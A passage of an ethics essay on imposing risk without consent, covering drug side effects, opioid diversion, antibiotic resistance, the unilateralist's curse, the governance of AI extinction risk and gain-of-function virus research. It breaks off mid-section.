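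If all those pregnancies continued and 30% of the babies had defects, there would be about 0.8 affected births per 1,000 courses. The true figure is lower because many of the pregnancies end in abortion or miscarriage, but it is still not near zero, and the child does not benefit from the mother's treatment. The FDA tolerates the risk because isotretinoin can clear acne that nothing else will, and because nearly all the women who take it avoid pregnancy. A ban would deny the drug to all of them because a few become pregnant. The FDA's judgement is reasonable, but it gives weight to the benefits for patients in a way that the Zika panel's standard for bystanders did not.

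### Opioids that reach other people

When the FDA judges whether a drug is safe, it usually assumes that people will use it as the label directs. This leaves out the risk to people who were not prescribed the drug, such as a teenager who takes his grandmother's painkillers. In American surveys, about half of the people who misused prescription painkillers said they had most recently got them from a friend or relative.

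The main legal protection against such diversion is the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. Doctors who prescribe strong opioids must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, pharmacists may not refill these prescriptions, and the government limits how much manufacturers can produce. These rules did not stop sales of prescription opioids from roughly quadrupling between 1999 and 2010, because most diverted pills were first prescribed lawfully.

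In 2016 the FDA asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for advice on opioids. Their July 2017 report, *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic*, recommended that the agency consider everyone an opioid might affect when deciding whether to approve it or keep it on sale. That would include people in the patient's household, people who obtained the drug illegally, and people who might move on to heroin or catch HIV from shared needles.

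The FDA had already considered risks to people other than the patient in the case of Opana ER, a strong painkiller that its manufacturer, Endo, had reformulated to make it harder to crush and snort. Some people began dissolving and injecting it instead, and shared needles spread HIV to more than 180 people in and around one small town in Indiana. In June 2017 the FDA asked Endo to withdraw the drug, the first time it had tried to remove an opioid from the market because of abuse, and Endo complied. In 2019 the FDA published draft guidance confirming that it would consider such risks when reviewing new opioids.

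It is hard to say who counts as a bystander here. A toddler who swallows a dropped tablet plainly does. An adult who buys Opana ER and injects it has chosen to take a risk, although addiction may have made the choice much less voluntary. The patients who lost the drug had done nothing wrong, and for some of them it may have worked better than anything else.

Restricting one drug can also push people towards another. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin made its tablets harder to crush. The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula found that heroin deaths then rose faster in states where more people had been misusing OxyContin. Between 2012 and 2020 American opioid prescriptions fell from 255 million a year to 142 million, but deaths from opioid overdoses roughly tripled, mainly because of illegally made fentanyl. Having fewer pills in bathroom cabinets probably prevented some people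 from becoming addicted. But the restrictions came too late for many people who were already addicted, and some patients in pain suffered when doctors cut their doses abruptly.

### Antibiotic resistance

A course of antibiotics kills vulnerable bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply and spread. Each course adds only a tiny amount to the problem, but a 2022 study in *The Lancet* estimated that resistant bacteria directly caused 1.27 million deaths worldwide in 2019.

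The most important protection for third parties is the prescription requirement, which even Flanigan would keep for antibiotics. But it depends on the judgment of doctors, whose first duty is to the patient in front of them. If there is a small chance that a child's sore throat is bacterial, an antibiotic may be a sensible precaution for him but bad for everyone else. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates that at least 28% of antibiotics prescribed outside hospitals are unnecessary. Since 2003 the FDA has required antibiotic labels to tell doctors to prescribe the drugs only for infections that are proven or strongly suspected to be bacterial, but doctors face no penalty for ignoring the label.

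Rules for institutions have probably done more. Since 2020, American hospitals that treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, have had to run a programme to control antibiotic use. In 2017 the FDA ended the use of medically important antibiotics to make farm animals grow faster, and sales of those drugs for livestock fell by a third in a year. Better infection control helps too. The CDC reported in 2019 that American deaths from resistant infections had fallen by 18% since its previous report in 2013. However, resistant infections caught in hospital rose by about 15% in 2020, when COVID-19 overwhelmed many wards.

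Nobody can trace a resistant infection to all the prescriptions that helped produce it, or warn the people who will catch it, whereas a volunteer with Zika can name her partner and a pharmacist can warn a woman who might become pregnant. People who have never taken an unnecessary antibiotic are still at risk from resistant infections whenever they need an operation.

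## Why individual consent fails when everyone is exposed

Antibiotic resistance endangers almost everyone, but it kills people gradually, and governments can change course as evidence builds. Other universal risks would give them no such chance. In the 1940s, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them judged this very unlikely, though their report called for more work. The project exploded its first bomb in July 1945. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that the people in charge did not know then, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not have caught fire.

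### The conditions that fail

If the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, the fire would have killed farmers in Argentina as well as the physicists in New Mexico. A patient can refuse an infusion of natalizumab, and people who live near a trial can keep away from the volunteers if someone warns them, but the farmers could not have avoided the risk from the test. Even a physicist who resigned in protest would still have been exposed to it.

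The farmer also knew nothing about the test, because the project was secret. Publicity would have helped only a little. A rocket passenger can accept a danger that nobody can measure, but only because the operator must tell her about it and she can then stay at home.

About two billion people are under 15. Parents can consent to an operation their child needs, but their authority rests on the child's interests and does not obviously cover a risk taken mainly for someone else's benefit. People who are not yet born cannot consent at all. That alone is not an objection to a project, because nobody consented to the state of the world they were born into. But a project that poisons the soil for centuries harms the people who will have to live on it, so they need some protection other than consent.

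Suppose an organisation could explain a risk to all of the world's roughly six billion adults, and only one in a million refused. There would still be 6,000 refusals, and if everyone had a veto, any one of them would stop the project. This is the problem of paralysis again, but the usual solutions, such as moving the activity or compensating the people it injures, are much less useful when everyone is exposed.

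### When nobody is left to pay

Strict liability makes an operator careful only if there will be a victim who can sue, a court that can hear the case and a defendant with money. The chemical company that could pay its victims only half a cent on the dollar already fell far short of the last condition. Human extinction would leave nobody to sue, hear the case or pay. Compulsory insurance would not help, because an insurer could sell cover against extinction very cheaply, knowing it would never have to pay a claim. A catastrophe that killed half of humanity would leave survivors with claims, but perhaps no solvent company and no working courts.

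An operator could instead pay everyone in advance. At the rate used for the cargo flights, $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of death, paying the world's eight billion people would cost $80 billion. A 1% risk would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion in total, several times what the world economy produces in a year. Even this is probably too low, because people usually want disproportionately more for large risks than for tiny ones. Some people would refuse any sum, and they would be exposed anyway.

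The operator would die too, so it has some reason to be careful, but its own death is only a tiny part of the loss. If the head of a company values her own one-in-a-million risk of dying at $10 and expects to make $1 million, she gains by going ahead, even though this imposes a risk valued at $80 billion on other people.

A government has more to lose because it has a whole population to protect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states deciding whether to race for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It finds that self-interest can favour a moratorium once the potential harm from a catastrophe outweighs the expected gain from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why that may not be enough. A shared danger gives each competitor a reason to wait, but waiting is worth less to a competitor who fears coming second.

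### The least cautious decide

Suppose twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to show that when any one of several groups can act alone, the most optimistic group decides for all of them.

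When any one of several groups can go ahead with a harmful project alone, the chance that at least one does so by mistake rises with the number of groups. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each of *n* groups independently has a chance *p* of wrongly concluding that the project is worthwhile. The chance that they all hold back is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With ten groups that each have a 10% chance of error, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

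| Number of groups | Each has a 10% chance of error | Each has a 1% chance of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |

In the model, all the groups want what is best for everyone, and their estimates are right on average. The outcome can still be bad because the highest estimate determines what happens, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overrated the prize.

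The 65% figure is correct only if the groups' mistakes are independent. If all ten relied on the same flawed study, they would tend to go wrong together, and the chance that any of them went ahead would be closer to 10%. Real groups share some of their evidence, so the chance is usually between the two. But groups that expect to profit may be more likely to fool themselves than the groups in the model.

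A group that alone favours a project can also partly protect itself by treating the others' restraint as evidence that it has made a mistake. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility will act more conservatively, though people often treat the curse as afflicting all agents. If this caution reduced each group's chance of error from 10% to 1%, the chance that at least one of the ten went ahead would fall from 65% to about 10%. Bostrom and colleagues agree that ideally rational agents could manage this, but doubt that people can usually do the necessary calculation. They suggest that groups could instead follow a majority vote. With ten groups and a 10% chance of error for each, the chance that six or more would make the mistake is only about 1 in 7,000, but voting works only if the losing side complies.

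National laws don't solve the problem, because the country with the most favourable view of a project can still allow it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies this to AI and cites a 2020 study that counted 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at AI with general human abilities. If all 72 could build a dangerous system and each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding to, the chance that at least one did would be about 52%. Far fewer have the money and computing power to build one, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

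The same arithmetic applies when one group takes a small risk repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance that AI development leads to human extinction. Häggström warns against treating such a figure as acceptable for each new AI model. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who defied the majority have done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss one such person, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. One failure came in 1859, when the landowner Thomas Austin released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia for hunting, and their descendants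 destroyed large areas of farmland. The historical record is an especially poor guide to extinction, because nobody would survive to record one person's mistake that killed everyone. The record does give a good reason not to demand conformity when a mistake would be limited or reversible.

### A larger risk or a different kind of wrong

People may find universal risks especially troubling because more lives are at stake, or because they think exposing everyone is a different kind of wrong from exposing a few. These claims need separate arguments.

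A project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected death toll of 8,000. A project with a 1-in-10 chance of killing everybody in a town of 8,000 has an expected death toll of 800. By that measure the universal risk is ten times worse. But each person in the town faces 100,000 times as much danger as each person in the world, and so has a far stronger complaint. Most people would surely be more outraged on behalf of the town.

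If the town had 80,000 people, both projects would have 8,000 expected deaths, so any remaining difference would have to come from something else. One possibility is that the operator could ask the townspeople for consent or offer to move them. That hardly makes the universal risk a worse wrong, since an operator who could have asked and did not has less of an excuse than one who could not ask. But it does leave fewer ways to make the universal risk permissible.

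Another difference is that nobody would survive the universal disaster. Suppose a third project gives each person in the world an independent one-in-a-million chance of death. Everyone's prospects are the same as under the universal risk, so ex ante contractualism treats the two projects alike. The expected number of deaths is also the same, but under the third project about 8,000 people will almost certainly die and humanity will survive. Endörfer's ex post version objects more strongly to the third project because its deaths are nearly certain.

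Anyone who thinks the shared risk is worse must therefore believe that extinction is bad in some way beyond the deaths of the people now alive. Philosophers disagree about this. Häggström cites a conservative estimate that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. Counting them raises the expected loss from 8,000 lives to ten billion. He also doubts that anyone should rely on multiplying tiny probabilities by such vast numbers, and considers the argument unnecessary when the danger to living people is already large. That is sensible for a risk of several per cent. For a risk of one in a million, though, the case for treating extinction as a different kind of wrong depends mostly on the premise that future people count. Without it, exposing everyone looks like the same wrong as exposing a neighbour, except that there are fewer ways to remedy it.

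### The risks of not acting

A ban can also lead to deaths. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, and researchers hope to use one to stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria, which kills roughly 600,000 people a year. A government that banned gene drives to protect ecosystems would leave people exposed to malaria, a risk they had not consented to either. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, notes that the drawbacks of a precaution include any other danger it increases.

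Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this objection furthest. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or cure ageing and raise that average to 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when 1,400 × (1 − *x*) > 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%. Bostrom considers only people who already exist. In many of his models, the best choice is a short pause before using the technology so that researchers can make it safer.

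The calculation depends on an enormous benefit that nobody can promise. It would also justify killing 97% of people now so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. If a lottery chose the survivors, everyone's life expectancy would rise, but very few people would agree to take part. Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says nothing about consent. The comparison with surgery makes this omission more striking, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent however much the operation would improve the patient's life expectancy. Bostrom is right that doing nothing is also dangerous, so a fair decision has to count the deaths on both sides, but this does not give a company or a single government the authority to decide for everyone.

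A related objection is that most of the people exposed would also benefit. If a technology cured cancer everywhere, the Argentine farmer would gain as much as its inventors, and Hansson's idea of a fair exchange of risks might justify exposing her. The objection is strong when the benefits do reach everyone. But Knutsson lists features that make imposing a risk worse, including that somebody else benefits and that somebody else decides, and sharing the benefits widely doesn't change who decides.

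Who decides still matters, because people's interests differ even when they agree about the facts. Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that waiting ten years would halve that risk. A healthy 20-year-old is almost certain to live another ten years, so waiting raises her chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits from 80% to nearly 90%. For an 85-year-old with a 1-in-4 chance of living that long, waiting lowers it from 80% to about 23%. Bostrom accepts that the best time to launch depends on a person's age, health and quality of life. People's values also differ. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that the moral views of people who work at AI companies are far from representative, and that some might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs.

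The last objection is that giving the most cautious person a veto imposes that person's choice on everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one group can block a project. If each of ten groups has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking something valuable, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will. Defenders of caution can reply that a government can lift a ban later, whereas nobody can undo extinction. That justifies some bias towards waiting, but the 85-year-old may die during the wait, and that is also irreversible.

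The objection succeeds against a universal veto, and Häggström says that a rule requiring everyone's agreement would be "a bit much". He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. People who voted against the project would still be exposed to it, so they would not have consented in the way a patient does.

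## What could stand in for everyone's consent

In one of Häggström's examples, a taxi driver reaches a drawbridge as it starts to rise and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. One refusal is enough to stop him. Someone who wants to take a similar risk with the whole world can't ask everyone, and eight billion people would never all agree. Four things might justify going ahead anyway: permission through democratic law, payment in advance, the agreement that informed people would give if asked, and a benefit to each person that outweighs the danger.

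### Permission through democratic law

Steel, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, defends the first of these for medical research, where a volunteer might infect people outside the study. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. No individual has a general right to veto the risks that other people impose on her.
2. A community as a whole does have the right to decide which risks its members may impose on each other.
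3. A democratic community exercises that right by making laws.
4. So researchers who obey the laws of a democratic state already have the community's permission.

To support the first premise, Steel imagines that driving to work very slightly raises a pedestrian's chance of death, while staying at home very slightly raises the chance that his floor will collapse onto the neighbour below. He has to do one or the other, so the pedestrian and the neighbour can't both have a veto. But it makes sense for the community to decide how people may drive and how strong floors must be.

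Steel was answering writers who want researchers to seek permission directly from local people, for example through advisory boards. He thinks such boards can be very useful. In the early 2000s the authorities in Cambodia and Cameroon cancelled trials of a drug to prevent HIV after public controversy, and better contact with local people might have saved the trials. But in his view consultation only improves the quality of a permission that lawful researchers already have. So researchers may sometimes accept less consultation to get a vaccine sooner, though they may never trade a volunteer's consent against the value of a study.

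One objection is that real democracies often represent minorities badly. Steel replies that if this removed a state's authority over research, it would also remove its authority over taxes, traffic and food safety, and no actual government would have any authority. He therefore makes an exception only for severe failures. His argument is persuasive for ordinary risks within one country.

This argument is less persuasive when the harm crosses a border, as one of Steel's own examples helps to show. French researchers tested whether an antibiotic could prevent sexually transmitted infections in gay men. The volunteers consented, but the trial could also affect other gay men, through their sexual networks and through antibiotic resistance. It could therefore affect everyone in France who has sex. Steel concludes that gay men alone should not have authority over such research. He also concludes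 that this reasoning has no natural stopping point, since the people affected might include nearly everyone now living or yet to be born. He stops at the democratic state because it is the largest existing body whose procedures we trust to make decisions legitimate.

That is a sensible place to stop for a trial whose effects fall mostly on French people. But if American law permits a project that could kill everyone, about 96% of the people exposed live outside the United States and had no vote. Steel's reason for not leaving the French trial to gay men alone is equally a reason not to leave such a project to Americans alone. A government that wanted to release gene-drive mosquitoes could seek agreement by treaty from the neighbouring countries they might reach, but for a risk to everyone it would need the agreement of governments representing most of humanity.

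Many of those governments could not speak for their own people. Steel compares a group whose state fails to represent it to an unconscious patient who has nobody to speak for him. In his example, Mr X loses consciousness in hospital, and doctors find a suspicious mass unrelated to his illness. They should wait before doing a biopsy, in case he wakes up or they find a relative. But if the mass grows more dangerous and there is little hope of either, they should treat him, because letting him die while they wait for permission would not respect him. Similarly, Steel would let researchers test whether reflective roofs protect people from extreme heat, even where no institution can give the community's permission, because almost everyone wants to avoid heatstroke and delay leads to deaths.

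Steel judges a project by how sure researchers can be about what adequate democratic institutions would decide if they existed. If the decision depends heavily on people's values and the researchers really don't know what it would be, that counts strongly against going ahead. Reflective roofs pass this test easily, but a project with a substantial chance of killing everyone does badly because people disagree so much about whether any benefit could justify the risk.

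Even a well-run democracy can permit something its citizens have never considered. The US Congress paid for the Manhattan Project, but most members did not know what the money was for, let alone that physicists had asked whether the atmosphere might ignite. On Steel's account, researchers who comply with the general law have permission until the state adds further requirements. This suits familiar activities better than new dangers, because legislators' silence is poor evidence of agreement if nobody told them about the danger. Häggström asks for elections in which the danger is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote in 2025 that AI development had no such mandate. The losing side still could not opt out, but a fair vote would give them a say in the decision and a chance to reverse it later, if that were still possible. They would have neither if a company decided alone.

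### Payment in advance

Nate Soares, who co-wrote a 2025 book calling for a global ban on advanced AI, has also made an argument for people who dislike bans. In *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023), posted under the username So8res, he proposed requiring AI companies to buy "apocalypse insurance" at a price that would make reckless projects unaffordable.

1. Nobody may take what belongs to other people without paying a price they accept.
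2. A company that gambles with other people's lives, and could not pay for the loss, keeps the winnings if it succeeds and leaves them with the damage if it fails.
3. So the gamble is a kind of theft unless the company compensates the people at risk.
4. If the loss would kill everyone, nobody could collect afterwards, so the company has to pay beforehand.

Ordinary insurance deals with the second premise by pooling money. Suppose each of a hundred firms has a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times what it owns. On average one of them will have an accident, and together they can cover the damage if each contributes a tenth of what it owns. No pool can compensate people after extinction, so Soares's scheme would instead buy each person's permission in advance. He compares it to charging airlines for the small danger they create for people on the ground.

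One reader of the post tried to calculate the bill. Superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, had put the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100 at 0.38%. The reader valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, which is about $105 trillion a year. The total is then 0.0038 × 20 × $105 trillion, or about $8 trillion, which is roughly $100 billion a year when spread over 77 yearly payments. The reader admitted that the calculation leaves out the value of human life. At the rate used for the cargo flights, $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of death, each of the world's eight billion people should receive $38,000. Spread over the same 77 payments, that would be nearly $4 trillion a year.

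The probability makes an even bigger difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over the future. Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

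| Chance of catastrophe | Yearly bill, based on 20 years of world output | Yearly bill, at $10 for each one-in-a-million risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $100 billion | $4 trillion |
| 5% (median AI researcher, 2023) | $1.4 trillion | $52 trillion |
| 50% (Irving) | $14 trillion | $520 trillion |

The largest bill is about 5,000 times the smallest. Different ways of valuing the loss account for a factor of about 40, and disagreement about the probability accounts for a factor of about 130. A car insurer can settle such disagreements with accident records, but there are no comparable records for extinction. Soares suggested using large prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices indicate how likely the events are. But traders who bet on extinction could never collect their winnings, so the market would probably understate the danger. If a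 regulator chose the probability instead, it would in effect be deciding whether the project could go ahead.

Some people would not accept the risk at any price. One commenter would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse it for any sum if they already had $50 million. This isn't irrational, because money is useless to the dead and a rich person has little left to buy. If payment justifies the risk only when the recipient agrees, everyone has a veto again, and a single rich person could stop the project. If payment justifies the risk even without agreement, someone else sets the price and forces the recipient to accept it. Governments sometimes force people to sell their land for a new road, but those owners can use the money to buy another house.

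Soares would let companies pay partly out of the value they expect to create, which opens a loophole. A company that planned to keep 10% of the universe and give humanity the rest could offer to keep only 9%. The extra 1% would nominally be worth far more than $100 billion a year, but nobody would receive anything now and the danger would not change. People would be relying on the project's success to make the risk worthwhile, which is the argument from expected benefit. But closing the loophole might price out a project with a 0.38% chance of disaster and a 99% chance of creating a utopia.

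Other libertarians might reject the comparison with theft. The economist Murray Rothbard held that people may use force only against threats that are "palpable, immediate, and direct", and feared that allowing force against vague future dangers would excuse tyranny. That limit seems too strict. If a man stacks dynamite against his neighbour's wall because he likes how it looks, she should not have to wait until he lights the fuse to stop him. But Rothbard was right to worry about abuse, since officials could describe almost any activity they disliked as a risk to civilisation.

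Soares agreed with his critics that the scheme was underspecified, but said he was not proposing a policy. He only wanted to establish that risking what belongs to others without being able to pay is a kind of theft, and that when everyone might die, the payment has to be made in advance. He favours a global halt enforced by governments because he doubts that the world could run such a scheme. His reply preserves much of his argument, because we can tell that a price of zero is too low without knowing the right price. But it also means that no company can yet cite payment to justify going ahead.

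### What informed people would accept

Doctors stabilise an unconscious crash victim without asking, because almost anyone in that condition would want them to. Hypothetical consent extends this reasoning to everybody. If nobody can ask eight billion people, perhaps a project may go ahead as long as each of them would accept it after learning the facts. (Contractualists ask the related question of whether anyone could reasonably reject it.)

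Relying on what people would agree to if asked works well for tiny risks. Häggström points out that crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. If the chance of killing everyone is 10^-30 and eight billion people are alive, the expected number of deaths is 8 × 10^-21. We know without a vote that people would accept this risk, since anyone who refused it would have to stay indoors.

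For larger risks, a lot depends on what "informed" means. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. A woman who would accept a risk of 0.38% might be horrified by one of 70%, so whoever chose the figure she was given would largely determine her answer. Telling her that the experts disagree would be more honest, but it would make her answer much harder to predict.

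The wording of a question can also affect people's answers. Stefan Schubert and colleagues found that most people, when asked plainly, did not regard extinction as uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed most of humanity. More people did when asked to think about the long-term consequences. Both groups knew what extinction meant, and it is not obvious which answer is the informed one.

People also value different things. Häggström thinks the average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse she would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. An enthusiast for long life could answer that she misunderstands what she really wants. Häggström calls this a kind of paternalism, and he is right, because her agreement would then depend on replacing her values with someone else's.

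Correcting people's factual mistakes is different from removing their concern for others. Bostrom lists several reasons why people's stated preferences may not match their narrow interests. They may be wrong about the danger, give the answer that sounds most respectable, or care about a grandchild or future generations. A theorist can ask what an old man would accept if he knew the true risk and still be asking about that man, but a theorist who also removes his concern for his granddaughter is asking about somebody else.

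Hypothetical consent is better at ruling projects out than at justifying them. If large numbers of well-informed people would clearly refuse a risk, nobody can claim that everyone would accept it. Showing that everyone would accept it requires predicting the answers of people who differ in age, wealth and religion, some of whom find defeating death repellent. A vote by randomly chosen citizens who had studied the evidence would be more reliable than a philosopher's guess. But those citizens could consent only for themselves unless a legitimate government gave them the authority to decide for others.

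### Surgery or Russian roulette

Fortune (2026) reported that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had accused governments of a "total dereliction of duty" for letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September, as saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

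Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die before long without the operation. If the surgery works, she gains many years of better health. Bostrom thinks Russian roulette is the wrong comparison, because a man who puts the revolver down will probably live for years and gains nothing by pulling the trigger. A sensible patient would consider how likely she is to survive the surgery, how much longer she would live and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available.

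In his simplest model, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person is a little over 30 and life expectancy at birth is about 73, so he assumes that people have about 40 years left. He supposes that a successful launch would reduce everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy young adult in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant rate, people would live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. A launch therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, which gives the 97% limit. If a successful launch added only 20 years, 60 would replace 1,400, which gives the 33% limit.

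These limits are averages, so they don't show the conflict between people with many years left and people with few. Someone with *L* years left gains from a 20-year extension only if (1 − *x*) × (*L* + 20) > *L*, that is, if *x* is below 20/(*L* + 20).

| Years left without superintelligence | Years left if it succeeds | Gains on average if the risk is below | Life expectancy at a 50% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
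| 8 | 28 | 71% | 14 years |
| 40 | 60 | 33% | 30 years |
| 60 | 80 | 25% | 40 years |

If Irving is right that the risk is about 50%, a launch would add six years to the life expectancy of the person with eight years left and subtract 20 years from that of the person with 60. At the median researcher's 2023 estimate of 5%, both would gain. Agreeing about the risk might therefore lead them to agree about their interests, but if the risk is between 25% and 71%, their interests conflict even if they agree about every fact.

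If the risk is 30%, the older person's life expectancy rises from 8 years to 19.6, and the younger person's falls from 60 to 56. Together they gain 7.6 years, so an official who wanted to maximise total years of life would go ahead. But a surgeon could not justify an operation that was bad for one patient by pointing out that it would help another. With the full 1,400 years, the conflict nearly disappears, because even the younger person gains at any risk below about 96%. How far people's interests agree therefore depends on the size of the benefit, which nobody knows.

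Life expectancy may also be the wrong measure. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, even with $10,000 added. His later models therefore give less weight to each extra year as life gets longer, so that the value of a life rises with the number of years to the power of 0.74. This weighting would lower the simple model's 97% limit to about 93% and its 33% limit to about 26%. But it implies that a person should accept any risk of death below about 40% for a chance to double her remaining years. Most people would surely refuse that too, so the weighting probably still understates how cautious they are.

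### Who is the patient?

The comparison with surgery leaves out future people. If a heart operation fails, the patient's children go on living. She might well refuse an operation that improved her own prospects if its failure would also kill her children and prevent any grandchildren. Bostrom does consider living people's concern for their relatives and friends. He argues that this roughly cancels out, because the old may want a delay for the sake of the young while the young may want to hurry for the sake of the old. But, as Häggström objects, the calculation doesn't include living people's concern for generations not yet born.

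Bostrom has replied that governments, too, spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future, and that it is worth working out what a moral view implies even if it is not the whole truth. Both points are reasonable, but people can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any. Suppose people in 1800 had been offered a technology with a 90% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of extending life to 1,400 years. The simple model would have favoured accepting, because the average outcome is 140 years of life, far more than anyone could then expect. Humanity would probably have died out, and no one alive today would have been born.

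A surgeon must also tell the patient about other treatments, but Bostrom's simplest model leaves out any alternative to superintelligence. If medicine could slow ageing without it, people could reasonably wait much longer for a safer launch. Bostrom agrees, and some of his later models include a sharp fall in death rates before launch, though he notes that progress on ageing has been slow. His critics complain that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. This is a serious gap, because his argument depends on how soon people will otherwise die.

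The 97% figure has attracted the most criticism, partly because the same arithmetic would justify a lottery that killed 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years of life. Bostrom answers that he never called a 97% risk acceptable. He claimed only that, under his assumptions, a launch would raise life expectancy if the risk were below that level. He also warns readers not to fixate on his numbers. On the lottery, he suggests that killing people may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue. That distinction may help defend a government that merely fails to stop a project, but it is much less help to the company that builds and launches the system, because the company would itself be doing something that might kill people.

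In his comparison, Russell also objected to private companies taking the gamble on behalf of everyone else, and that objection would stand even if the odds were good. The surgery analogy does not answer it, because a heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation, and humanity is not a single patient. One of Bostrom's readers protested that his analysis leaves the date of the operation to a planner who never asks what the patients want.

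He replied that the surgical patient presumably makes the final decision, and studying the trade-offs can help her make it. With AI, he said, one can ask how each choice would affect different people without settling who should choose. He added that the actual decision will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, and it fits his statement in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he also concedes that expected benefit cannot replace consent. A company that cannot ask everyone still needs permission from a body entitled to decide for them.

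## Biological research that could start a pandemic

In the early 2000s the H5N1 bird flu virus killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to find out which genetic changes would help it spread among mammals, so that health officials could look for those changes in wild viruses. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts that both teams created viruses that spread more easily than the natural ones. A US advisory board asked them to delay publication because somebody might use the details to make a weapon. In early 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but the pause lasted more than eight months.

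Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it, such as altering bacteria to produce insulin, is harmless. The dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier, more contagious or harder to treat.

Researchers who do these experiments are participants in much the same way as trial volunteers. They know which virus they are handling, are trained, and can take another job. The people they could infect have no such choice. In 2004 a student caught SARS at a virology institute in Beijing. Her mother, who looked after her, died of it, and nine people had fallen ill by the time health officials stopped the outbreak. Flu would be harder to stop, because people can spread it before they feel ill.

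A drug trial mainly offers benefits to patients with one disease, whereas a better flu vaccine could help almost everyone the research endangers. By Hansson's test of a fair exchange of risks, that might justify exposing them. But rich countries usually get new vaccines first, and the research may not produce a vaccine. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, apply a rule from the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics written after the trial of Nazi doctors. They argue that scientists should run such experiments only if the humanitarian benefits offset the risks and no safer method could achieve the same benefits. The Code's first rule is that every research subject must consent, which is impossible when the whole world is exposed.

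### Two estimates of the danger

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used accident records to estimate the danger of working with a contagious new flu virus. They needed three figures:

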